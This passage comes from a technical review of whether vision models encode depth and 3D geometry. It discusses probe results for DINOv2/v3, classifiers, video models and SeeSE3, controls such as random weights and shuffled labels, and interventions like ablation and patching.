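Both datasets complicate the comparison. The developers of DINOv2 used NYUv2 to select its training images, which may have helped the model with rooms. For NAVI, El Banani and colleagues trained the probes on photographs of 34 objects and tested them on the same objects in other poses and surroundings. A powerful probe could learn and store the objects' shapes itself, so the model's features would need to supply only each object's identity and pose.

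### Newer models

The ranking by type of training has largely held since then. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a successor to DINOv2 with seven billion weights and compares it with other models using a linear probe on the last layer. On NYUv2, the RMSE was 0.309 metres for DINOv3 and 0.372 for DINOv2. The two caption-trained models in the comparison had larger errors, 0.494 for SigLIP 2 and 0.590 for Perception Encoder. DINOv3 also led on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car.

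Size is only part of the explanation. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Vision, a model with one billion weights that beat the seven-billion-weight DINOv3 on NYUv2. During training, the researchers hid the patches that contain boundaries and made the network reconstruct those boundaries from the surroundings. The network found the boundaries itself, without human labels or measured depth. A compressed version with 0.3 billion weights still matched DINOv3. Edges often mark places where depth jumps, so training on them may make depth easier to read out, but the comparison with DINOv3 alone cannot show that this caused the improvement.

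### Where depth appears in a classifier

Sanghavi asked which layers carry depth in a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained only to sort images into some 21,000 categories. The network has 12 layers and divides each image into 196 patches. Sanghavi measured the average depth of each patch in NYUv2, trained a separate probe for the input vectors and for each layer, and repeated everything with a network whose weights were random. The average errors on 654 test images, converted to metres, were:

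| Layer | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Linear probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 1.127 | 1.110 | 1.195 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 1.007 | 1.112 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.934 | 1.111 |
| 6 | 0.878 | 0.920 | 1.094 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.947 | 1.122 |
| 12 (last) | 0.992 | 1.261 | 1.091 |

The network with random weights had a best depth error of about 1.07 metres, compared with 0.875 metres for the network trained on categories. Training therefore reduced the error by about 20 centimetres, or 18%, although Sanghavi gives the improvement as 23%. Sanghavi suggests that the random network does as well as it does because its patch vectors still contain their positions, and the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces.

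Sanghavi also trained probes to detect whether a patch contains an object boundary, and these did best at layer 5. For depth, layers 5 and 8 tie at 0.875 metres, layer 6 is three millimetres worse, and the RMSE at layer 8 is only two millimetres better than at layer 5, so the results reach a plateau. Sanghavi places the best depth result at layer 8 and therefore describes a hierarchy in which boundaries emerge two or three layers before depth, but the table does not support a depth peak at that layer.

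A weaker claim about the order survives. By layer 3, the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement over the input vectors, while the depth probe, at 1.076 metres, had made only about 20%. Boundaries become readable first, and depth follows at layers 4 and 5. Both become harder to read at the last layer, which Sanghavi attributes to the network discarding spatial detail that does not help it choose a category. (Sanghavi's further experiments, which alter the activations, concern whether anything depends on this depth signal.)

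*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a different pattern in a 24-layer version of DINOv3. Across 100 images from NYUv2, depth became steadily more predictable towards the last layer. However, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each image, and they describe no test on other images. Each regression has 1,024 weights, one per feature, but a photograph at NYUv2's original size of 640 by 480 pixels has only 1,200 patches. A regression that large would explain about 85% of the variation even in random numbers. Its size does less to explain the rise across layers, because every layer has the same number of features. Wang and colleagues also found that pairs of images with similar depth maps had increasingly similar average features in later layers. That may partly reflect the type of room, since two corridors will have similar depth maps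 and similar features.

The errors in Sanghavi's study cannot be compared directly with those in other studies, because a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the features. Sanghavi's RMSE at layer 8 was 1.22 metres, worse than the 0.95 metres that El Banani and colleagues obtained from CLIP, their weakest model. But El Banani and colleagues used a much larger probe and 36 times as many training images. When Danier and colleagues put a transformer classifier and CLIP through the same linear test on NYUv2, the classifier did much better, with depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 71% of pixels, compared with 44% for CLIP.

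### Do the features contain the cues that people use?

A model might carry depth information because it has learned the image cues that human vision relies on. Danier and colleagues built one task for each of six such cues and tested the features of 20 models on them. The table shows results for CLIP, DINOv2 and Depth Anything V2, a depth model built on DINOv2. The horizon and vanishing point scores are the percentage of predictions close enough to the right answer. The other tasks are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%.

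| Cue | Task | CLIP | DINOv2 | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon | 27.6 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object | 62.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object | 58.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Perspective | Find the vanishing point | 58.4 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in 3D | 68.4 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
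| Texture gradient | Decide which part of a textured plane is closer | 66.7 | 80.3 | 90.0 |

Models that ranked high on these tasks also tended to rank high on depth estimation in NYUv2, with moderate to high correlations for every cue. The correlation was weaker for texture. CroCo, which learns to fill in one view of a scene from another, had the best texture score, 92.4%, but scored only 68% on NYUv2 depth, far below DINOv2's 88%. Danier and colleagues suggest that training on several views helps models capture fine surface detail, but such training evidently doesn't guarantee good depth estimates for a whole room.

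The correlations don't show whether a model combines its cues into a shape. Each task has its own probe, and the horizon one probe finds need not agree with the vanishing point another finds. Some tasks may not need geometry at all, since recognising a van and a car is often enough to decide which is larger.

To test whether the cues contribute to depth estimation, Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks and repeated the depth probe. The share of accurate pixels fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.1%. It rose to 88.5% when they gave the probe both the old and the new features, but not when they replaced the new features with random noise. Combining old and new features also raised CLIP's share from 43.8% to 44.3%. These gains are small, and some of the photographs for the size task came from NYUv2, the dataset used for the depth probe. Results also improved slightly on another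 dataset, in which people had judged which of two points was closer.

A low depth score could mean that the researchers probed the wrong part of the model. In the same study, Danier and colleagues also trained linear probes to name ImageNet categories from the patch vectors. CLIP scored 0.59%, although it is well known for recognising objects, apparently because its category information sits in the extra vector that the probe left out.

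### Models trained on video

Video encourages a network to learn geometry in a way that single photographs don't, because it shows the same surfaces from changing positions. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed several video models and two other models for comparison. Their probe takes the features of four frames from a clip and passes them through four pairs of attention layers, which mix information within each frame and then between frames. Three output parts then predict a depth map for each frame, the position of the camera, and a "point map". The point map gives the 3D position of every visible pixel in the coordinates of the first frame, so all four frames must share one coordinate system.

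WAN2.1 is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues extracted its features by adding noise to the video, running one denoising step and recording the activations. V-JEPA is a video model trained without labels, and Fast3R is trained directly on 3D reconstruction. DINOv2 processed each frame separately. Errors are relative to the size of the scene, and the point errors are multiplied by ten. The camera score combines accuracy at thresholds up to 30 degrees, and higher is better.

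| Model | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, objects | Depth error, scenes | Camera, objects | Camera, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.209 | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.214 | 0.613 | 0.619 | 0.558 |
| WAN2.1 | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.151 | 0.323 | 0.736 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.145 | 0.514 | 0.769 | 0.637 |

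WAN2.1 came close to Fast3R on objects, which were in Fast3R's training data, and beat it on cluttered scenes, which were not. So a network can learn features rich in 3D information by learning to generate video. The best features came from the middle layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the late layers specialise in producing each frame's pixels, much as Sanghavi suggests that a classifier's last layer specialises in categories.

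On scenes, DINOv2 had a lower depth error than V-JEPA but nearly twice the point error, so a depth score can leave out a lot. DINOv2's features support reasonable depth for each frame, but the probe has to learn how the frames fit together. The point map is therefore a better test than depth of whether a model represents one definite shape, although it tests a video rather than a single photograph.

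Huang and colleagues halved the width of their probe to check how much it contributed to the results. The models' ranking on scenes stayed the same, but point errors rose by between 8% for V-JEPA and 25% for WAN2.1. The correct answers came from VGGT, a reconstruction network that saw all the frames, rather than from measurements, so a probe that reproduced VGGT's mistakes would score well. VGGT builds on DINO features, which would, if anything, have favoured DINOv2.

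### How exact is the recovered depth?

Many models trained without measured depth carry information about depth in ordinary scenes, but it is often coarse. In the chalk example, the depths of the flat pavement and the half-metre pit differ by an average of 81 centimetres over the five rows, which is about as large as Sanghavi's error of 88 centimetres.

A probe can also score better on depth and still get the shape wrong. Under the 1.25 ratio, it could report a pit 37 centimetres deep in a level pavement and be marked correct at every pixel. The false floor would lie 1.87 metres below the camera instead of 1.50, so every distance to it would be 24.7% too large. DINOv2's 93% in rooms is compatible with errors of this kind. The error would show up in the surface normals at the pit's back wall, which would be 90 degrees off. But even DINOv2's normals were more than 11.25 degrees off at 38% of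 room pixels, and an error of 11.25 degrees tilts a surface by 20 centimetres per metre.

A readout may also need little from the model to recover coarse geometry. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, a readout given only geometric measurements recovered the viewing direction about as well as one given model features, as long as the test views stayed within the training range.

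## When does a successful readout show geometry and not just image cues?

In familiar scenes, a probe can learn to predict depth without a 3D representation. On level ground, it needs only the patch positions, which a vision transformer's features already contain. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, measured two weaker but still useful cues in photographs with known depth. When two objects were at clearly different heights in the image, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases. When they clearly differed in apparent size, the larger one was closer in 58.1% of cases.

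A probe can succeed in two ways even if the model represents no definite shape. The features may only pass on the image and the patch positions, while the probe learns from its training labels how these relate to depth. Or the model may have learned to measure cues such as height, size and shadows, which the probe adds up. In both cases, the probe would also succeed on new photographs of the same kind. A higher score would not show that the model represents shape, because a better combination of cues would also raise the score.

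Restricting the probe to a linear map doesn't remove the problem. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the classical result that if a network computes enough different nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity, even if the functions are random. The paper demonstrates this with points that have two coordinates. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned each point into 256 numbers, which an untrained network then processed. Once that network had about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, just as it did from a trained network.

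### A driving network that relied on height in the image

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found a depth model that depended heavily on one cue. They studied MonoDepth, which had learned from pairs of stereo images in the KITTI street scenes. There are two simple ways to find the distance Z to a car on a flat road:

Z = fH/h, from the car's size

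Z = fY/y, from the point where it meets the road

Here f is the focal length, H the car's true height, h its height in pixels, Y the camera's height above the road, and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the car.

To separate the effects of size and position in the image, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in other images, at simulated distances from one to three times the original. When size and position changed together, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only position changed, the estimates were slightly too large and more scattered. When only size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

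This result shows which cue mattered, but it doesn't show that the model lacked geometry. If a car shrinks while its wheels stay at the same point on the road, the image fits a smaller car at the same distance. So an output that ignores size can still describe one consistent scene.

The contact-point formula also requires the horizon's position in the image, which changes when the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated tilt by cropping images at different heights, and found the horizon implied by each depth map by extending its road surface to infinity. The implied horizon moved by only about 71% of the true shift. In unaltered images, the figure was 60%. For the camera used in the pavement example, a car that meets the road 100 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. If a tilt moves the whole picture down by 20 pixels but the model's implied horizon moves down by only 12, the car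 will meet the road 108 pixels below that horizon, and the model will place it at 1500/108 = 13.9 metres.

Even that error could be coherent, because a horizon 8 pixels off corresponds to a road with a slope of about half a degree. The estimated distances to the cars would then have to be wrong by the amount that this slope implies. Van Dijk and de Croon found that tilt did change the estimated distance to obstacles, but they did not compare the size of that change with the amount implied by the horizon error.

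The study's tests with unusual objects point more clearly to a shortcut. When a fridge and a dog were pasted onto the road, MonoDepth predicted flat road in their place. With a dark shadow underneath, both appeared in the depth map, although the fridge reached only as high as the gap between its two doors. MonoDepth still predicted a nearly complete car after the car's middle was cut out, as long as its bottom and side edges remained. It could thus output a solid object from a few edges and miss an object that lacked them. The study covers one network and one dataset, and it examines outputs rather than internal features.

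### How much can the probe do by itself?

A first check is to compare the trained model with a network that has the same architecture and patch positions but random weights. If a probe does equally well on both, training has added nothing that the probe can use. In Sanghavi's study, training reduced the error by about 20 centimetres. But the comparison cannot rule out that training only taught the network to measure image cues.

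The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues shows that random features can sometimes match trained ones, but photographs vary in far more ways than the two in the simulation. With 768 features, Sanghavi's random network still did much worse than the trained one. A random network's performance depends on the data, so researchers have to measure this baseline each time.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a further test, called reverse predictivity. Instead of predicting a property from the features, it predicts the features from the property and calculates the share of their variance that this explains:

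R²(reverse) = 1 − (unexplained variance of the features) / (total variance of the features)

Suppose a network has 100 unrelated features with equal variance, and one of them is exactly the depth. A linear probe will recover depth perfectly, yet depth explains only 1% of the features' total variance. In the simulation, a linear probe recovered the two coordinates equally well from three networks, but the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in a wide random network, 78% in a trained network and 99% in one whose training also penalised large weights.

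When Kutluozen and colleagues applied their tests to six pretrained vision transformers, the models' features showed more structure than random features, but scene variables were far from dominating them. This is only weak evidence against definite shape, because a vision model must also represent colours, materials and categories, so a shape could be fully specified and still account for little of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues add that a property encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low, because all their tests are linear.

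A different check gives the probe a task that it can only solve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The features should not encode these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

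| Probe | Part of speech | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise almost everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights and using fewer training examples could also help, but the popular method of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so small differences in accuracy between layers may reflect how easily a probe can identify the items rather than how much the layers encode.

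The same check would suit El Banani and colleagues' NAVI test, which reuses objects from training. A researcher could assign each object an arbitrary number and train the probe to output that number for every photograph of the object. If the probe succeeds, it could also have memorized the objects' shapes in the original test.

However, success on arbitrary labels does not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task with such labels, even though other evidence in the study suggested that the method was highly selective. The paper questions whether all of this accuracy comes from the probe, because the probe should then learn the task equally well from any features.

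When nothing recurs between photographs, there is nothing to memorise, and researchers can shuffle the labels instead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does this for 14 frozen image networks, retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to find the scores expected by chance. Shuffling exposes a probe with enough adjustable weights to fit any set of answers. This check would have been useful for Wang and colleagues' regressions, which had nearly as many weights as patches. A score close to the shuffled ones does not prove that the information is missing. The 2026 study averages the features over all patches, and notes that a low score may only mean that such a probe recovers little.

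Limiting a probe's size has the same drawback. Huang and colleagues instead gave every video model a probe of the same size and the same training data. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the best model encodes shape or image cues.

### Training the probe where the cues are useless

Researchers can control for image cues by training the probe on scenes where those cues don't predict depth. Zou and Marttinen did this with vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about an image. They rendered pairs of objects so that the closer one was larger as often as smaller, and higher as often as lower. They averaged the features over each object's patches, subtracted one average from the other in each pair, and trained a linear probe to predict from the difference which object was closer.

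In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, the probe was more than 97.3% accurate on rendered scenes in every language-processing layer. On photographs, its accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 91.7% across layers.

Zou and Marttinen then replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and kept the probe, the question and the patch positions the same. On photographs where height pointed to the wrong object, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, and a mismatched photograph had a similar effect. The probe therefore depends on the actual picture. The 40.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the patch positions probably still biased the answers slightly in the wrong direction.

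A probe might also learn that cups are usually closer than sofas. To check this, Zou and Marttinen tested it on combinations of categories that were absent from its training data. It was 84.4% accurate on these, compared with 84.5% overall, so apparent size, height and category are unlikely to explain the result. Texture and shadows still could, and which of two objects is closer is much less information than an object's shape.

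### Two spheres that never move in the image

Peize Ding's experiments in *Beyond the Training Cameras* go further by testing a set of 2D measurements directly against the models' features. Each of the 48 computer-generated scenes contains a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around them, the program adjusts the camera's orientation and focal length to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels. Their positions in the image therefore give no information about the camera, but their apparent sizes, shading and shadows change, and so does the appearance of the floor.

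The probe has to recover the viewing direction α, the horizontal angle of the camera relative to the pair. Its input is the average of the features in a small square at the centre of each sphere. Because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, the probe predicts cos α and sin α, which together identify the angle. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

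For comparison, Ding trained decoders on the position and area of each sphere's outline instead of the model's features. Some also use measurements of the shadows. One decoder is linear and another is a small neural network.

All of them learned from cameras on six circular paths. The test used scenes absent from training, with cameras on four elliptical paths. Ding grouped the test views by their distance from the nearest training camera, measured in units of the gap between the spheres. Views within 0.25 units count as inside the training range, and views at least 0.5 units away count as outside it. The table gives the average errors in degrees.

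| Input to the decoder | What the model learned to do | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Generate images from text | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Generate images from text | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generate images from text | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Generate images of a given category | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| DINOv2 | Match features across views of one image | 2.6 | 6.8 |
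| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | Match images with captions | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Sphere measurements, linear decoder | – | 9.3 | 101.6 |
| Sphere and shadow measurements, neural network | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |

The neural network with 2D measurements does as well as the models inside the range, so even an error of two degrees there would not be evidence of a 3D representation. Outside the range, the network's error is 63 degrees, while seven of the eight models have errors between about 6 and 8 degrees.

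Geometry suggests why the measurements fail. Suppose the two spheres are one unit apart and the camera is in line with them, one unit from their midpoint. The nearer sphere is half a unit away and the farther one is 1.5 units away, so the nearer one looks three times as large. If the camera is two units from the midpoint, the nearer sphere looks only 1.67 times as large (2.5 / 1.5). A decoder trained to interpret size ratios at one camera distance will therefore misinterpret them at another.

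The better extrapolation does not come simply from the images as the models receive them. When Ding trained the same linear readout on each model's input, before the first layer, the readout's errors outside the range were 73 to 98 degrees. This test does not fully replace a comparison with a randomly weighted network, because in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, random features also extrapolated poorly at small widths but almost caught up with trained ones at large widths.

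### One plane for every scene

Ding also asked how the features encode the direction. For each scene and camera path, Ding took the difference between the two spheres' features, subtracted its average, and fitted

h(α) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

where h(α) is the remaining difference and w₁ and w₂ are two vectors with as many entries as there are features. Together they define a plane, in which the features trace a loop as the viewing direction changes. As in reverse predictivity, the formula predicts the features from the property, which is more demanding than predicting the property from the features.

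The same w₁ and w₂ had to work for all scenes, including new ones. Finding such a plane within one scene would be unremarkable, because any feature that changes smoothly as the camera goes around will partly follow a cosine and a sine. Across scenes, w₁ and w₂ explained 71% of the variance in PixArt-α and between 41% and 87% in the other models. In PixArt-α, they explained none of it when the labels were shuffled. They explained only 5% when Ding used the features of one sphere instead of the difference between the two, so the plane encodes a relation between the spheres.

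A strong plane did not guarantee a good readout. Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane, at 87%, and the largest error outside the training range. As Ding notes, a shared plane also does not prove that a model represents an abstract angle, because an image cue that changes with direction in the same way in every scene would produce one too. (When Ding edited the plane in PixArt-α, the generated viewpoint barely moved, so being readable does not make it a control of the scene.)

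### Where the extrapolation breaks down

Ding repeated the test with other objects and surroundings, training new probes each time. These are the errors outside the training range, in degrees:

| Scene | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | 2D measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, different lights | 8.1 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| Spheres, different colours | 11.8 | 6.0 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, different floors | 39.8 | 16.7 | 63.4 |
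| Cubes at varying angles to the pair | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Shapes, colours, floors and lights all varied | 58.5 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

Changing the light's position between scenes made little difference, so the probe does not depend on a fixed link between shading and viewing direction. Both models fail on cylinders and aligned cubes outside the range, although their errors inside it are below 4 degrees.

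Ding argues that the top of a cylinder and the faces of an aligned cube reliably indicate the viewing direction in the training views, but also change with the camera's elevation. Every test view outside the range has an elevation absent from the training views near that direction, so a probe that relied on the top of the cylinder would fail. Elevation and distance from the training cameras always change together in the experiment, so it cannot show which of them causes the errors.

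The plane carries over between spheres and cylinders better than the readout does. In PixArt-α, the planes for the two shapes have an overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical, and the angles within them agree to within 9 degrees. A probe can therefore fail even when much of the underlying code is unchanged, because it has also learned cues that happened to work in training.

Scanned household objects were the most realistic test and gave the least favourable results. No model had a single plane that worked across all the objects. Each pair of objects had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variance in PixArt-α, and readouts trained on one pair failed outside the training range. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still extrapolated with an error of 14 degrees and MAE with 22, while PixArt-α did no better than chance. The 2D measurements were already off by 49 degrees inside the training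 range, so they are a weak alternative explanation here. The stronger result for spheres shows that features can encode more than the obvious 2D measurements, but it does not establish a general code for viewing direction in real scenes.

### Do the features form a coordinate system?

Camera movement could be readable from a model's features even if those features are not organised like space. In space, "one metre forward" means the same thing wherever a person stands. *SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision features have this property. SE(3) is the set of rigid motions in 3D space, each of which combines a shift with a rotation and takes six numbers to describe. The paper took its question from Henri Poincaré, who argued that a being unable to move could never acquire the concept of space.

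Researchers used videos of static rooms with known camera positions and reduced each frame to a single feature vector. Their simplest test needs no training. For each of 256 frames, it finds the ten frames with the most similar features and the ten with the most similar camera positions and orientations, excluding frames close in time. It then measures how much the two lists overlap. The overlap was 0.37 for DINOv2 and 0.11 for the same architecture with random weights. Models trained explicitly on 3D reconstruction reached about 0.35 to 0.40. Similar features therefore tend to come from similar viewpoints, but this could be because nearby viewpoints produce similar images.

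A stricter test asks whether one linear map W can convert any change in the features into the camera's movement ΔP:

ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the feature vectors of the two frames. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average movement. Every model essentially failed, with −0.28 for DINOv2 and at best 0.09 for V-JEPA 2.1, a video model. Chen and colleagues then added a small trainable network φ, the "Poincaré adapter", which transforms each frame's features separately before the subtraction:

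ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁))

DINOv2 with the adapter reached about 0.65 on new frames from the same three rooms. Chen and colleagues conclude that the features lie on a curved surface, which the adapter flattens.

The researchers' own results cast doubt on this explanation. In one set of experiments, φ was a linear map, and DINOv2 still scored 0.61. A linear map cannot flatten a curve, and when φ is linear, the second formula is a linear function of z₂ − z₁, like the first. The improvement must then come from how the researchers fitted the map or from the layer and frame pairs they used. One likely reason is that they stopped training after at most four passes through the data, which limits overfitting. The 0.65 is also the best test score among 676 settings. The 0.61 is more reliable, since it averages 15 runs of one setting, and the network with random weights scored −0.12 in the same kind of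 test.

The adapter might succeed just by measuring how much of the first picture is still visible in the second, so Chen and colleagues tested pairs of frames with almost nothing in common. Nine of the ten indoor scenes they used from the 12-Scenes collection had such pairs. R² was positive in four of these nine scenes for DINOv2 and in five for V-JEPA 2.1. Over all these pairs, the median rotation error was about 20 to 22 degrees, compared with 68 degrees for predicting the average movement. The adapter can therefore succeed without shared content, although it had already trained on other frames from the same room and could have learned where things are in it.

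New rooms are a harder test, and some of the structure carries over to them, though the exact coordinates do not. After training on 553 rooms, the adapter predicted rotation better than the average in 53% to 55% of 62 new ones. In a related experiment, the researchers used the adapter to predict the features the camera would see after a given movement, and then looked up the frame with the most similar features. This worked better than staying at the starting frame in 58% to 68% of 31 new rooms, but untrained adapters also did better in 42% to 81% of them. Trained adapters showed an advantage only after the researchers refitted the linear part to each new room. They then succeeded in 87% to 97% of the rooms, compared with 6% to 42% for untrained adapters.

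Rotation was also easier to recover than movement through space. Across 3,328 adapter settings, 88% gave a positive score for rotation but only 27% did for the distance moved. When a camera turns, each pixel's shift depends only on the pixel's position and the focal length f. When the camera moves sideways by v metres, the shift also depends on depth, because a point at depth Z shifts by fv/Z pixels. Doubling both v and Z leaves the shift unchanged, which is known as scale ambiguity. Rotation, the most reliable result in *SeeSE3*, therefore requires the least knowledge of 3D shape. Chen and colleagues state that they do not test whether features encode the geometry of the scene itself.

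### What a test with illusions should take from this

The most important rule is to train probes on ordinary scenes and never on the illusions. Suppose a researcher trains a depth probe on hundreds of chalk drawings of pits, all labelled as flat pavement. The model's features almost certainly distinguish chalk from asphalt, so the probe can learn that chalk means flat. If the labels described real pits instead, the probe could just as easily learn that chalk means a pit. Both probes would succeed on new drawings, but neither would show which shape the model's features specify. The layer and the size of the probe should also be chosen without using the illusions, because picking the version that gives the most striking result on them is a form of training on them.

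The ordinary scenes need some care too. If most dark patches in the training photographs are hollows, the probe may learn that dark means deep and then report a pit in the drawing by itself. Following Zou and Marttinen, a researcher could include as many dark patches on level ground, such as puddles and fresh asphalt, as dark hollows. The other controls could look like this:

| Control | For the chalk pit | What it would reveal |
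|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network | A "pit" that comes from patch positions and the probe's training scenes |
| Arbitrary or shuffled labels | Retrain the probe with meaningless depths | A probe that can fit anything |
| 2D measurements only | Predict depth from row, brightness and the directions of outlines | A "pit" that follows from a few image cues |
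| Outside the training range | Test on real pits that are deeper, or seen from a different height, than any in training | A probe that fails on unfamiliar scenes even when they are real |

The decoder with 2D measurements is especially hard to outperform here, because the artist designs the drawing to reproduce the outlines and shading of a real pit. The decoder may well predict a pit too, and then finding one in the model's features would add little evidence of geometry. The comparison becomes informative when the decoder and the probe disagree, for instance if redrawing the back wall in pale chalk changes the decoder's output but not the probe's. Even then, the probe might be using a 2D measurement that the researcher did not think to give the decoder.

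Testing the probe on real pits matters most when it finds no consistent shape in a drawing that imitates a pit. The drawing is unlike ordinary photographs, and Ding's cylinders show that a readout can fail on such images even when much of the underlying code is intact. If the probe also fails on unfamiliar real pits, its failure on the drawing is not evidence about the model. If it reads them correctly, the problem more likely lies in the model's features than in the probe.

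## Does the model use the geometry that a probe finds?

A probe can pass every control in the previous section and still read information that the model does not use. Researchers add the probe to the network, and the network's later layers may never combine the features the way the probe does. To find out whether they do, researchers change the features and see what happens to the output.

### Three conditions for a representation

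Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. They were meant for language models but suit vision models equally well:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about a particular input.

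Harding treats these three conditions as components that many philosophical theories share, not as a strict definition. A successful probe is enough to establish the first, but establishing the other two requires interventions.

The third condition requires more than information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, in this sense, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. No feature could carry the information that the chalk drawing is a pit, because there is no pit. Harding uses a statistical notion instead. Across many photographs, the activations reduce uncertainty about whether the ground is hollow, but the activations for any one photograph can still be wrong.

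Calling the features wrong, and not just unusual, requires a standard of correctness. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a state has to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to judge it, and that statistical information doesn't provide such a standard. Harding's standard is how the later layers use the features. The features misrepresent the pavement as a pit if the later layers process the photograph as though it showed a pit. If those layers don't use whatever the probe reads as "pit", the error is only in the probe's reading.

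*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. That may be reasonable for a general theory, but the condition is hard to avoid here because without it there could be no coherent errors.

Illusions are valuable here because they can produce errors for an intervention to correct. A hollow depth map is already right for a real pit, but wrong for a chalk drawing of one. If the features represent a pit, they should push everything downstream towards "pit", including the distances, the row where the wall begins, and any label that depends on hollowness. Changing the features to "level pavement" should then reverse these effects, so that the depth at row 400 falls from 5 metres to 3.75. Harding calls this a "correct" intervention, and counts it as evidence of misrepresentation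 if the output improves in a way that fits the property.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from a model's activations. If the output gets worse, the model relied on what the researcher removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset.

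Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on ViT-B/16, the architecture Sanghavi probed, here trained to recognise sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced a first-layer activation with one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. The same swap worked in the second and third layers. Patching measures the effect on the model's own output, but the inserted activation contains everything that part of the network had computed about the sound. The test therefore shows where the decisive information passes but not which property of the sound mattered.

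Steering moves a model's activations in a chosen direction and continues the computation from there. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, steers a model's features from one object towards another and checks whether the model then identifies the second object.

Harding adds two requirements. The edit should change only one property, which further probes can check, and the output should change in an expected way. For example, if an edit removes information about whether a sentence's subject is singular, a language model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities, not switch to "was". For an image classifier, removing depth should impair classification more for categories that depend on shape than for those recognisable by colour or texture.

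### Removing the depth direction from a classifier

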